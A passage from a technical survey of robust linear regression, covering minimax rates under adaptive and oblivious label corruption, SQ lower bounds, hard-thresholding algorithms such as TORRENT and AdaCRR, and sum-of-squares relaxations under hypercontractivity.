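Keeping only the examples whose input vector x is long fails when there are many inputs, because high-dimensional Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. For d = 1,000, the length is about 31.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A threshold of 30 keeps about 99% of the examples, and a threshold of 34 keeps about one in 2,400. The examples above 34 are hardly more informative than the rest, because the size of ⟨v, x⟩ limits the error in a direction v, and making a vector 8% longer than average increases that size by only about 8% in a typical direction.

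The learner therefore has to select examples separately for each direction, according to |⟨v, x⟩|. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this with regression depth, which Peter Rousseeuw and Mia Hubert introduced in 1999. Take a candidate vector of coefficients b and a direction v, and find the share of examples for which a small step from b in the direction v would bring the prediction closer to the label. The regression depth of b is the smallest such share over all directions:

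depth(b) = min over v of P(⟨v, x⟩ · (y − ⟨b, x⟩) ≥ 0).

On clean data, a step from the true β in any direction improves the fit to half of the examples, so β has depth 1/2. A step from a wrong candidate directly away from β improves the fit to fewer than half, so that candidate has lower depth. *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* (Gao, 2017) showed that the deepest candidate attains the minimax rate under Huber corruption in several regression problems, including sparse regression.

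The truncated version counts an example in the direction v only if |⟨v, x⟩| ≥ t. With d = 1,000 and t = 2, each direction uses about 4.6% of the examples. Every example still counts in some directions, such as the direction of x, where the projection equals the length of x, about 31.6.

The proof compares three quantities:

- The adversary can change the truncated depth of any candidate by at most ε times the share of examples with |⟨v, x⟩| ≥ t.
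- A candidate at a small distance r from β has a depth below the maximum by at least a multiple of t · r/σ times the share of examples with |⟨v, x⟩| between t and 2t.
- Sampling error changes the depth of every candidate by at most a multiple of √(d/n).

Both shares are of about the same size and cancel, which leaves a corruption error of order σε/t. The sampling error does not shrink with the number of examples kept, so dividing by that small share makes it larger. The resulting bound is

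‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ C(σ/t)(√(d/n) · e^(t²) + ε),

and t = ½√log(nε²/d + e) gives the minimax rate.

This threshold depends on ε, which the learner rarely knows. Lepski's method, a standard technique, handles this by computing an estimate for each of several assumed values of ε. It then uses the smallest value whose estimate agrees, within the error bounds, with the estimates for all larger values.

### Why no estimator can do better

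Under Huber corruption, the adversary can make two sufficiently close candidates indistinguishable at any sample size, but it cannot do so when the inputs are clean and the corruption rate is fixed. For example, suppose there is one input variable x, ε = 0.1, and the two candidate slopes are 0.1σ apart. The adversary can make the label distributions identical wherever the two predictions differ by at most 0.28σ, which is wherever |x| ≤ 2.8. About 99.5% of the examples then contain no information about which slope is correct, but a large enough sample will include enough of the other 0.5% to identify it. A lower bound therefore has to account for how slowly this information accumulates.

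Diakonikolas and colleagues measure it with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. They choose at least 2^d unit vectors, no two within distance 1/2 of each other, and multiply each by δ to get the candidate coefficient vectors. Picking the right candidate out of 2^d requires information proportional to d. If n examples supply much less, the learner will often choose wrongly, and its error will be at least δ/4. Comparing only two candidates would replace log(nε²/d + e) in the bound by about log(nε²). With d = 10⁶, n = 10⁸ and ε = 0.1, that would make the bound about three times too small.

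The adversary must now make very many distributions look alike at once, which it can do by the method of the two-point argument. The candidate label distributions have densities p₁, …, p_m, and the upper envelope of these densities is the largest p_j at each point. If the area under the envelope is at most 1/(1 − ε), the adversary can fill in the gap between each density and the envelope, so the learner sees the same data in all m cases.

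For Gaussians with standard deviation σ, the number of candidates hardly matters. The envelope is never higher than the peak of a single Gaussian, 1/(√(2π)σ). If the means lie in an interval of length w, the area under the envelope exceeds 1 by at most w/(√(2π)σ), however many means there are. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide any number of means in an interval of length 0.28σ, almost exactly the largest distance at which it can hide two.

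At an input x, the candidate predictions are δ⟨x, v_j⟩. The adversary hides all candidates for which |⟨x, v_j⟩| is at most about 1.25σε/δ, though the proof uses a cruder bound, under which examples can provide information once |⟨x, v_j⟩| exceeds half that value. For δ = σε/5, even the cruder bound allows information only from examples with |⟨x, v_j⟩| above 3.1, which are about 0.2% of the examples in any one direction. This share falls like e^(−c(σε/δ)²) for some constant c. Setting n times the information per example equal to a multiple of d and solving for δ gives the same rate as the upper bound, because the truncated depth estimator relies on exactly the examples that the adversary cannot disguise.

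### How large the gain is

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With ε = 0.1 and a million examples per coefficient (n/d = 10⁶), nε²/d is 10,000 and √log(10,000) is about 3.0. Ignoring constants, the corruption term falls from 0.1σ to 0.033σ, while √(d/n) is 0.001. Halving the term takes about 5,200 examples per coefficient, and cutting it to a quarter takes almost 900 million. A model with 100 inputs would need about 80 million examples to cut it to a third. The one-dimensional table, which has no hidden constants, shows a similar reduction, with the bias falling from 0.112σ to 0.042σ for a million examples and a threshold of 3.

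The gain is larger if extreme inputs are more common. Diakonikolas and colleagues extend their result to inputs for which the density of ⟨v, x⟩ is proportional to exp(−|s|^γ/2) at the value s, in every direction v. The Gaussian has γ = 2, and γ = 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The corruption term becomes

σε/(log(nε²/d + e))^(1/γ).

At ε = 0.1 and n/d = 10⁶, Laplace inputs reduce the term about ninefold instead of threefold. The minimax rate does not depend on γ when there is no corruption or under Huber corruption. Bounded inputs give no such gain. With one input variable that always lies between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the adversary can make two slopes 0.28σ apart indistinguishable at every possible input value, so an error of 0.14σ remains however large n is.

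Heavy tails also make the assumption of clean inputs more important. At a threshold of 3, the one-dimensional estimator uses 0.27% of Gaussian inputs. If recording errors turned 0.1% of all inputs into large values, more than a quarter of the examples it uses would have corrupted inputs.

### Evidence that fast algorithms cannot reach the rate

To maximize truncated depth, the learner must search over candidates and, for each one, over all directions. This is practical with two or three inputs, but a grid of 6^d directions grows from 216 points at d = 3 to more than 10¹⁵ at d = 20.

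One way to get a faster rate would be to correct the median regression estimate. If the learner knew the direction u in which this estimate is wrong, it could keep only the examples with large |⟨u, x⟩| and proceed as in one dimension. But finding u is hard, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the adversary can hide it from a broad class of algorithms.

Their main computational result concerns statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which work only with approximate averages over the data. To reach an error of σδ with δ well below ε, such an algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or use a tolerance of about d^(−cε²/δ²), for some constant c. The second option corresponds to about

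d^(Ω(ε²/δ²))

examples, where Ω again hides a constant. With unlimited computing, about (d/ε²) · e^(ε²/δ²) examples are enough, up to a constant in the exponent. The dimension enters this second count only as a factor of d. In the first count it is raised to a power, and that power quadruples each time the target error is halved. With a number of examples that is polynomial in d, an SQ algorithm therefore cannot push the error below a constant multiple of σε.

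The proof uses the simpler task of deciding whether the labels depend on the inputs at all, meaning whether β = 0 or β = δv for an unknown unit vector v. Any accurate estimator of β could be used to solve this task, so if the task is hard, estimation is hard too.

If the clean labels are scaled to have variance 1, the inputs of clean examples with a given label y are standard Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to v. Along v, they have mean δy and variance 1 − δ². With δ = 0.01, the inputs of clean examples labeled 1 average 0.01 along v instead of 0. A fast algorithm could find v from this difference, for instance by averaging y · x over the data.

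The adversary cannot choose the inputs, but it can cancel the difference by giving the label 1 more often to inputs on the negative side of v. With ε = 0.1, the corrupted examples labeled 1 must average about −0.09 along v to offset the shift of 0.01 in the clean ones, because 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.1 · 0.09. The adversary does the reverse for the label −1. The shifts in the corrupted examples sum to zero across all labels, so the inputs remain exactly Gaussian and the corruption rate is ε everywhere.

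After the mean, the adversary cancels the deviation in the variance, then in the third moment, and so on up to some order m, which its budget limits. The deviation to be cancelled at order i is proportional to δ^i. Corrupted examples make up only a share ε of the data, so their deviation must be about 1/ε times as large in the opposite direction. Cancelling the deviation in one moment without changing the other m − 1 moments can also multiply the correction by up to (Cm)^(i/2). The corrections must keep the probability density nonnegative, which is possible as long as m is at most a small multiple of ε²/δ².

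The simplest correction, a polynomial multiplied by the Gaussian density, breaks this rule. The polynomial is unbounded, so subtracting the correction would make the density negative far from zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a duality argument to prove that bounded corrections with the right moments exist, but they don't give a formula for them.

Once the first m moments match, an algorithm needs moments of order m + 1 to detect v. In d dimensions there are about d^(m+1) of these, and the random errors in estimating them hide the effect of v unless the sample size is of order d^(Ω(m)). Earlier work on non-Gaussian component analysis, the problem of detecting a single unusual direction in otherwise Gaussian data, had proved that this is hard for SQ algorithms when moments match. The same construction shows that tests based on polynomials of degree up to a small power of d also need d^(Ω(ε²/δ²))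 examples. Tests of such high degree serve as a proxy for algorithms with running times far beyond polynomial. Earlier computational gaps for regression with clean inputs were at most quadratic and concerned oblivious adversaries.

The evidence does not rule out a polynomial-time method with a third of median regression's error, because d^(Ω(ε²/δ²)) is polynomial in d when the ratio ε/δ is fixed. Such a method might still need a high power of d examples. This case matters in practice because a threefold reduction is about the most that realistic sample sizes allow, even with unlimited computing.

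Two papers on missing data suggest what such a method might look like. In their model, the adversary can hide examples but not falsify them. It hides each example with a probability that can depend on the example's values but is at most ε. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, estimate the mean of a Gaussian when ε is constant. Reaching an error of ρ requires roughly d · e^(1/ρ²) examples with unlimited computing and roughly d^(1/ρ²) for SQ algorithms. They give a polynomial-time method that needs close to the second number of examples.

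Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, found a similar gap and a different algorithm for the same problem. The algorithm first computes a rough estimate of the mean and subtracts it from the data. If the remaining error is large in some direction, one of the low-order moments in that direction must differ noticeably from its Gaussian value. The algorithm collects the directions with unusual moments and searches exhaustively only among those. The number of these directions depends on ε and the target accuracy but not on d.

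In linear regression with hidden examples, the computational gap almost disappears. Verchand and colleagues prove that, for small ε, the smallest possible error is of order σε/√log(1 + nε²/d), the same form as with false labels. Minimizing a convex loss comes within a factor of log log(n/d) of this error. In both regression problems the useful information is in the tails, so the computational barrier must come from the adversary's power to falsify labels.

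No algorithm for regression with false labels is known to match the SQ bound. Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), for example, studies how many examples fast algorithms need when the adversary corrupts inputs as well as labels.

### Which adversaries allow the error to vanish

The faster rate depends on the corruption rate being at most ε at every input. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare seven models of corruption for Gaussian inputs and ask which of them allow a consistent estimator at a small fixed ε.

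| Adversary | Inputs clean? | Can the error vanish? |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, replaces the noise | Yes | Yes |
| Oblivious, replaces the whole label | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, rate ε at every input | Yes | Yes |
| Total budget, rate ε on average | Yes | No |
| Huber, with a limit on the density of outliers at each input | No | No |
| Huber | No | No |
| Any distribution within total variation distance ε | No | No |

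Of the seven adversaries, the fixed-rate adaptive one is the strongest that allows consistency. In the four models below it in the table, the minimax rate is σ(√(d/n) + ε), so no estimator achieves the faster rate once the adversary can concentrate its corruptions on some inputs.

The proof for the total budget uses two opposite coefficient vectors, β and −β. At each input x, the adversary corrupts exactly the share of labels needed to make the two cases identical. This share grows with the gap between the predictions ⟨β, x⟩ and −⟨β, x⟩. On average it is at most a constant multiple of ‖β‖/σ, so a budget of ε is enough to make β and −β indistinguishable for some β of length proportional to σε, at every input and for any sample size. In one dimension with ε = 0.1, the adversary can make the slopes 0.19σ and −0.19σ indistinguishable by corrupting about 7% of the labels at |x| = 0.5, 13% at |x|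 = 1 and 30% at |x| = 3. An adversary limited to 10% at every input could not hide the difference at |x| = 3.

Such an adversary can also make the truncated estimator's error unbounded. With ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 2, the estimator uses only 4.6% of the examples, so the adversary can falsify all of their labels with less than half its budget. The error of ordinary median regression stays bounded at this budget, so truncation is a poor choice if annotators make more mistakes on unusual inputs.

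The distinction between a fixed rate and a total budget also explains the error in Chinot's lower bound. He argued that corrupting only labels reduces accuracy as much as corrupting inputs and labels together, and his proof applied the two-point argument to the joint distribution of x and y. There, the adversary places outliers at pairs (x, y) that are more likely under one candidate than under the other. Two slopes make similar predictions near x = 0 and very different ones at large x, so large inputs are more common among the outliers than in the clean data. For two nearby slopes in one dimension, the density of outlier inputs is almost four times the clean density at x = 3 and zero at x = 0. The construction therefore corrupts the inputs, although the theorem is about corrupting only labels.

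Dalalyan and Thompson based their claim of optimality, up to logarithms, on a lower bound for Huber's model, but that bound does not apply when the inputs are clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out this error and show that the total-budget construction, which leaves the inputs clean, gives a valid lower bound of order σε. The same construction supports Dalalyan and Thompson's claim because their adversary can choose which labels to corrupt.

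Chinot's upper bound remains correct, but it assumes that the adversary does not choose which examples to corrupt based on their inputs. Corrupted examples are then no more common among inputs with large projections than among others, up to sampling error, and the proof for truncated depth still works. The convex losses he studied are therefore not minimax optimal in his setting when the inputs and noise are Gaussian, although they may be close to the best that a fast algorithm can do.

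## When most labels are corrupted independently of the inputs

An adaptive adversary that controls half of the labels can make that half follow a second linear rule. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) point out in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* that no algorithm can then tell which rule is true. An oblivious adversary cannot imitate a linear rule, because its corruptions don't depend on the inputs. Even if it corrupts 99% of the labels, with errors of any size, a convex method will still find the true coefficients if there are enough examples.

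### Why unrelated errors cancel

Suppose a learner estimates a number β from n labels of the form β + η, where the errors η are symmetric around zero. A share α of the labels is clean, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the rest are far from β. False labels fall above β as often as below it, so on average they do not move the median. By chance, the number of labels above β typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, which puts the median about √n/2 labels away from β. Only clean labels lie close to β, about 0.4αn/σ per unit of distance, so the typical error of the median is about 1.25σ/(α√n). With α = 0.01, this is 0.125σ for a million labels and 0.0125σ for 100 million.

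If 10,000 of a million labels are clean, a learner who knew which ones could average them and have an error of 0.01σ. Without this knowledge, the error is about 12 times as large in this example, but it still goes to zero as n grows. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/α² instead of 1/α.

This argument fails if the errors are not symmetric. If 99% of the labels are too high, the median is one of the false labels. In regression, symmetric inputs can make up for asymmetric errors. Let y = βx + η, where x is standard Gaussian and η is independent of x. If we multiply x and y in each example by the same random sign, the slope β stays the same, the inputs are still Gaussian, and the new errors are symmetric and independent of the new inputs. The learner doesn't have to flip the signs, because median and Huber regression depend only on the absolute residuals |y − bx|,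 which the flips don't change.

For example, suppose that σ = 1 and that 99% of the labels have 10,000 added to them. The corrupted labels make the slope look steeper at positive inputs and shallower at negative inputs. With a million examples, these effects cancel well enough for median regression to have a typical error of about 0.125. Least squares also has no systematic error here, but its random error is proportional to the size of the corruption and is about 10.

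Without an assumption about where the errors are centred, only the slopes of the line can be recovered, not the intercept. Adding 10,000 to nearly all labels produces the same data as raising the intercept by 10,000 and corrupting the few labels that were left unchanged.

### How many examples Huber regression needs

d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, worked out what this costs with d inputs. They measure labels in units of the ordinary noise, so α is the share of labels whose error is at most 1, and they use the Huber loss with threshold 2. For standard Gaussian inputs and n ≥ Cd/α², they prove that with high probability

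‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ C′√(d/(α²n)),

where C and C′ are constants. The estimator is therefore consistent once n grows faster than d/α², even if the clean share α itself shrinks as n grows. An earlier analysis of the same estimator needed about d²/α² examples. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the requirement fell from 100 million examples to 100,000.

No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/α satisfies the assumptions up to a constant, since a fraction of about 0.8α lies between −1 and 1. Even without an adversary, noise this wide causes an error of order √(d/(α²n)) for every method. If α is below √(d/n), no estimator is consistent.

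The proof compares the same two forces as the proof for median regression under an adaptive adversary. At the true β, each example pulls on the estimate by its input times its residual, with the residual clipped to [−2, 2]. An adaptive adversary can align these pulls so that their average is proportional to ε. The signs of oblivious errors are unrelated to the inputs, so the pulls point in random directions and their average has length of order √(d/n), however many labels are false.

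The curvature of the loss limits the error. An example adds curvature only if its residual lies between −2 and 2. If the estimate is off by a vector u, the residual is η − ⟨u, x⟩, so every example with |η| ≤ 1 and |⟨u, x⟩| ≤ 1 adds curvature. A share α of the examples satisfies |η| ≤ 1. For Gaussian inputs and a u of moderate length, a constant fraction of these also satisfies |⟨u, x⟩| ≤ 1, so the curvature is of order α. Dividing √(d/n) by α gives the error bound.

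The earlier analysis required |⟨u, x⟩| ≤ 1 for every example. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so the condition is guaranteed only if u is shorter than 1/√d. The argument therefore works only if the error √(d/(α²n)) is below 1/√d, which requires more than d²/α² examples. d'Orsi and colleagues let some examples violate the condition, so their argument works for any u up to a constant length.

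The smaller α is, the more the result depends on the errors being independent of the inputs. Suppose α = 0.01 and an adversary who sees the inputs controls one label in 1,000, while the other false labels are oblivious and very far from the true values. With unlimited data, the adversary can push the median regression estimate about 0.1σ away from β. If the adversary controls one label in 100, the same fraction as are clean, the error is unbounded. Annotators who consistently rate a certain kind of input too high could have the same effect.

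### Inputs that spread the information

d'Orsi and colleagues prove the same rate for the prediction error without assuming Gaussian inputs. Their result holds for any fixed inputs, provided the errors are independent and symmetric and the column span of the input matrix contains no approximately sparse vectors. The input matrix has one row per example, and its column span is the set of all lists of n predictions that a coefficient vector can produce. The last condition means that in every such list, any Cd/α² entries hold at most 81% of the sum of squares. Gaussian inputs satisfy it easily when n is large enough, because for a typical coefficient vector it takes the largest third of the predictions to reach 81%.

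Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose α = 0.01 and one input variable is zero in all but 20 examples. With probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, all 20 labels are false, and the data then contain no usable information about that variable's coefficient. This case shows that the condition must exclude predictions concentrated on fewer than about 1/α examples. The theorem excludes concentration on as many as Cd/α² examples, and d'Orsi and colleagues think that their condition is probably stricter than necessary.

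For independent Gaussian inputs, another method uses only medians. For each coordinate j, it takes the median of the ratios y/xⱼ over the examples. The other coordinates also affect y, but they are independent of xⱼ, so their contribution acts like additional oblivious noise. The method then subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels and repeats the procedure on fresh examples. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of an upper bound on ‖β‖, which the learner must supply. The running time is proportional to nd, about the time it takes to read the data, and the bound on the squared error is only a factor of log d larger than for Huber regression.

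d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* that if only s of the d coefficients are nonzero, adding an ℓ1 penalty to the Huber loss makes about (s log d)/α² examples enough. They also studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix when most of its entries are false. Their error is larger by a factor of order 1/√α than if the learner knew which entries to ignore, and they proved that this factor is unavoidable. In the example with 10,000 clean labels among a million, the median's error is larger by the same factor, up to a constant.

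### Hard thresholding: fit, discard, refit

Huber regression limits the influence of a suspicious label, while hard thresholding discards the example. Adrien-Marie Legendre recommended this in 1805, in the work that introduced least squares. Bhatia and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called TORRENT, which repeats three steps:

1. Fit least squares to the examples currently in use, which at the start are all of them.
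2. Compute the residual of every example, including those discarded earlier.
3. Keep a fixed number of examples with the smallest residuals, and return to step 1.

In the ten-point example with labels y = 2x and a false label of −80 at x = 10, the first fit has a slope of about −0.6. The false label has a residual of about −74, and the largest among the others is about 23. Discarding the example with the largest residual in absolute value removes the false label, and the second fit has a slope of exactly 2.

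Bhatia and colleagues prove that TORRENT recovers β exactly if the inputs are Gaussian, the clean labels contain no noise, and fewer than 1/65 (about 1.5%) of the labels are false. This holds even against an adaptive adversary, who chooses which labels to corrupt after seeing all the data. The fit is wrong only because of the false labels still in use. To stay in use, false labels must have residuals no larger than those of the clean examples they displace, and the clean examples' residuals are small when the fit is nearly right. Under these conditions, the combined size of the errors in the labels still in use falls by at least a tenth in each round. If the clean labels contain ordinary noise, the bound on the error in the estimate of β levels off at a multiple of σ.

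In simulations, TORRENT tolerated far more corruption. With 50,000 inputs and 40% of the labels corrupted, one variant was more than 20 times as fast as the best solver for a convex method that gives each label an outlier variable, and it was more accurate. Larger errors made TORRENT more accurate, because they are easier to spot, but made the convex method less accurate. The simulated corruption was oblivious, with random errors added to randomly chosen labels, so these results do not show that TORRENT can withstand an adaptive adversary who corrupts 40% of the labels.

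*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2017 method by Bhatia and others was consistent under oblivious corruption, but only for ε below about 1/100. It also gives a case in which keeping a fixed number of examples fails. The true slope is 0, there is no noise, the single input is Gaussian, and the adversary corrupts 80% of the labels by adding 1 to each. TORRENT keeps the 20% of examples with the smallest residuals. If it reaches a slope of about 0.8, it stays there. About two thirds of the examples it keeps at that slope are corrupted ones with inputs between 0.8 and 1.7, whose label of 1 is close to the line. The failure requires a bad starting point, since a least-squares fit to a large sample would start near the correct slope.

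Suggala and colleagues' algorithm, AdaCRR, chooses a new cutoff in each round. It sorts the sizes of the residuals into bins of equal width and finds the first bin that contains few examples. It keeps every example below this bin, discards every example above it, and compares the size of each residual inside it with a random cutoff near the middle. Because few examples are close to the cutoff, a small change in the fit hardly affects which ones remain. The remaining errors are therefore still almost independent of the inputs and largely cancel. The random cutoffs help AdaCRR escape bad fits like the slope of 0.8.

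AdaCRR tolerates a corrupted share of up to 1 − c/log log n, for a constant c, and its error is of order (σ/α)√(d/n), up to logarithms. Ignoring constants, the clean share it needs falls only from 0.38 to 0.30 as n rises from a million to a trillion, whereas Huber regression with d = 100 needs a clean share of only √(d/n) = 0.01 at a million examples. The main advantage of AdaCRR is speed, since each round is an ordinary least-squares fit and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. In Suggala and colleagues' simulations, it was up to 100 times as fast as Huber regression.

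AdaCRR also needs a rough value for σ, and it is unclear whether one can be estimated from the data when most labels are corrupted. Choosing the Huber threshold raises the same problem.

*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) extends the idea to models trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Before each step, the method draws k examples, ranks them by their current loss, and picks one at random from those below a chosen quantile. The main guarantee covers many convex losses and holds however the corruption arises, but it requires k to be more than twice the total number of corrupted examples in the data, so it never applies when most examples are corrupted. A second analysis allows any k and gives a convergence rate that depends on how often the method picks a corrupted example.

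### When the clean labels are exact

Learning requires d/α² examples because even the clean labels contain ordinary noise. Suppose instead that the clean labels are exact, so that y = ⟨β, x⟩ + z, where z is independent of x and equals zero with probability at least α. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao studied this model as error correction, where part of a message arrives garbled and the rest arrives intact.

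Without ordinary noise, about d/α examples are enough if computing is unlimited. When the inputs are Gaussian, a wrong coefficient vector can exactly match at most d labels, because it has only d numbers to adjust. The true β matches about αn labels, so once αn is safely above d, the learner can recover β exactly by finding the vector that matches the most labels. A brute-force search would fit a vector to every set of d examples, which is infeasible for large d. Ordinary noise rules out this method, because even the true β then matches no label exactly.

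Known efficient algorithms, including Huber regression, need about d/α² examples whether or not there is noise. Ignoring constants, that is 10 million examples instead of 100,000 when d = 1,000 and α = 0.01. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, October 2025) gives evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the factor 1/α². It proves that a statistical query (SQ) algorithm that makes polynomially many queries needs the equivalent of √d/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

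For d = 1,000 and α = 0.01, this is about 316,000 examples, roughly three times the number needed with unlimited computing. The bound exceeds d/α only if α is below 1/√d, about 0.03 here. At α = 0.1, the bound is about 3,200 examples, fewer than the 10,000 that any method needs, so it is evidence of a gap only when clean labels are rare.

Like the SQ bound for adaptive corruption, this bound concerns the easier task of detecting whether the labels depend on the inputs. If they do, y = ρ⟨v, x⟩ + z for an unknown unit vector v and a strength ρ only slightly larger than α. If z were standard Gaussian, even a learner with unlimited computing power would need about √d/ρ² examples to tell the two cases apart. But a Gaussian z is never exactly zero, so no labels would be clean.

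Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use a discrete Gaussian, which takes only the values 0, ±s, ±2s and so on, with probabilities proportional to the Gaussian density at those points. With s = 0.025, about 1% of the errors are exactly zero. Restricting a Gaussian to a grid hardly changes its averages. Even on the integers, the discrete version of a standard Gaussian has a variance within about two parts in ten million of 1.

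For a given label, the possible values of ⟨v, x⟩ also form a grid, with spacing s/ρ. If ρ is larger than s by a logarithmic factor, an SQ algorithm gets almost the same averages as it would with ordinary Gaussian errors, so it needs about as many examples. An algorithm that works with individual labels might still do better by exploiting that every error is an exact multiple of s.

Known algorithms use d/α² examples, which is √d times the lower bound of √d/α², or about 32 times for d = 1,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that fast algorithms need d/α² examples. Their construction cannot prove this, because an efficient test solves their version of the problem with about √d/α² examples.

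Averaging the products y · x over the data is one way to see why. If the labels do not depend on the inputs, the squared length of this average is about d/n, with random variation of order √d/n. A dependence of strength ρ adds ρ², which is larger than the random variation once n exceeds about √d/ρ². The direction of the average is still mostly random at that point and becomes a good estimate of v only when n exceeds about d/ρ². A proof of the conjecture would need a different construction, in which a fast algorithm needs about d/α² examples even to detect the dependence.

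## Sum-of-squares relaxations for regression

The guarantees so far mostly assume clean inputs and noise that is unrelated to the inputs. If the adversary can alter inputs, a single distant example can tilt the median regression line by any amount. If the noise depends on the inputs, median regression can give a poor answer even without an adversary. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 0 in 60% of cases and 10x in 40%. A slope of 4 has the smallest mean squared error, 24. Median regression returns a slope of 0, which fits most labels exactly but has a mean squared error of 40.

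Klivans and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that handles both problems. They assume a nasty adversary, who may replace both the inputs and the labels of any εn examples. In this section, β is the coefficient vector with the smallest mean squared error on the clean distribution, opt is that error, and err(b) is the error of any other vector b.

### Searching for a subset that a linear function fits

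In the ten-point data with the false example at x = 100 and y = −800, searching all sets of nine examples would still find the right slope, because the nine true examples fit a slope of 2 exactly and no other nine fit any slope exactly. Klivans and colleagues start from this idea. The learner searches all subsets of (1 − ε)n examples for the one with the smallest least-squares error and returns the linear function that best fits it.

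With 100 examples and ε = 0.1, there are more than 17 trillion subsets to try. Hard thresholding avoids trying them all, but it fails when inputs are false. Its first fit to the ten points has a slope of about −7.7, which gives the false example a residual of about −28 and the true example at x = 9 a residual of about 87. The method therefore discards the true example, and it repeats the mistake in later rounds.

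Klivans and colleagues write the search as a problem about polynomials. Each example gets a weight wᵢ, and the learner also guesses what the original sample (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) looked like. The program minimizes

(1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − ⟨b, x′ᵢ⟩)²

over the weights, the guesses and b, subject to

- wᵢ² = wᵢ for every i, which allows only the weights 0 and 1,
- Σ wᵢ = (1 − ε)n,
- wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = 0 and wᵢ(yᵢ − y′ᵢ) = 0 for every i.

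The guess for an example must equal the observed example if its weight is 1 but is unconstrained if its weight is 0, so the program can place the weight-0 guesses exactly on the fitted line, where they add no error. The true clean sample is an allowed set of guesses, so the minimum is at most the error of β on that sample, which is close to opt.

### When a good fit on the subset is a good fit on the clean data

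The best-fitting subset may include false examples and leave out true ones, and the function that fits it may be badly wrong about those left out. An example adapted from Klivans and colleagues shows that no algorithm can avoid this without an assumption about the inputs.

The example has two inputs and a label y that is uniform between −1 and 1. In 98% of examples, both inputs equal y. In the remaining 2%, one input equals y and the other equals 100y. There are two cases, depending on whether the first or the second input is the one that always equals y. In either case, predicting that input gives a linear rule with no error. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can make the data identical in both cases by swapping the inputs in half of the rare examples. Any linear function then has a mean squared error of at least about 0.31 in one of the cases, while always predicting zero has an error of 0.33.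 A smaller ε doesn't help the learner, because the adversary can still do this if the rare examples are rarer and more extreme.

The difference between the two inputs is zero in 98% of the examples and very large in the rest. Hypercontractivity excludes such directions. For an even number k ≥ 4, it requires that every direction v satisfy

E⟨v, x⟩^k ≤ C · (E⟨v, x⟩²)^(k/2)

for a fixed constant C. With k = 4, a Gaussian satisfies this with C = 3, whatever its covariance. The difference between the inputs in the example needs C = 90, and C grows like 1/ε as ε shrinks. Rescaling or mixing the inputs linearly does not change C, so the condition allows some inputs to vary far more than others. A bound on the variance alone would be too weak. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove that it leaves an error that does not vanish as ε goes to zero, even with one input and no noise.

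Under hypercontractivity, a function that fits the chosen subset must also fit the clean data. For k = 4, the argument takes three steps.

1. At most 2εn clean examples are missing from the subset, εn because the adversary replaced them and εn because the search discarded them. The others contribute no more to err(b) than the error on the subset.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the missing examples contribute at most √(2ε) · √(E r⁴), where r is the residual of b on a clean example.
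3. The residual r is the residual of β plus ⟨β − b, x⟩. Hypercontractivity bounds the fourth moment of the second part by the square of its second moment, so √(E r⁴) is at most a constant times err(b) + √(E(y − ⟨β, x⟩)⁴).

The missing examples therefore hold at most a share of order √ε of err(b), plus a term that depends only on β. If r is Gaussian and 2ε = 0.02, step 2 limits their share of the squared error to √(0.02 · 3), or about 24%. At least 76% of the error must then show up on the subset, where the search would notice it. Moving the share of err(b) to the other side gives

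err(b) ≤ (1 + O(√ε)) · (error of b on the subset) + O(√ε) · √(E(y − ⟨β, x⟩)⁴),

where O hides a constant factor.

### Turning the proof into an algorithm

The search described so far takes exponential time. The sum-of-squares method makes it efficient because each step of the argument above has a particularly simple kind of proof.

A sum-of-squares proof shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. If the variables must satisfy constraints, the proof may also use those constraints, multiplied by other polynomials. Its degree is the highest degree of any polynomial in it. Suppose, for example, that the d inputs are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

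3(E⟨v, x⟩²)² − E⟨v, x⟩⁴ = 2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴ + … + 2v_d⁴.

The right side is a sum of squares, so this identity proves hypercontractivity with k = 4 and C = 3 in all directions at once. A distribution is certifiably hypercontractive when its hypercontractive bound has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof. Examples include Gaussians with any covariance, the uniform distribution on the hypercube, strongly log-concave distributions (whose density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's), and linear transformations of these. Products of these distributions are also certifiably hypercontractive, as are mixtures of them whose weights are not too small.

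Suppose a solver returned a probability distribution over solutions of the polynomial program instead of one solution. The average of b over that distribution would still satisfy the error bound from the previous subsection. Each solution satisfies the bound, and the squared loss is convex, so the error of the average is at most the average of the errors. But finding such a distribution is no easier than finding a solution, so Klivans and colleagues replace it with a pseudo-distribution.

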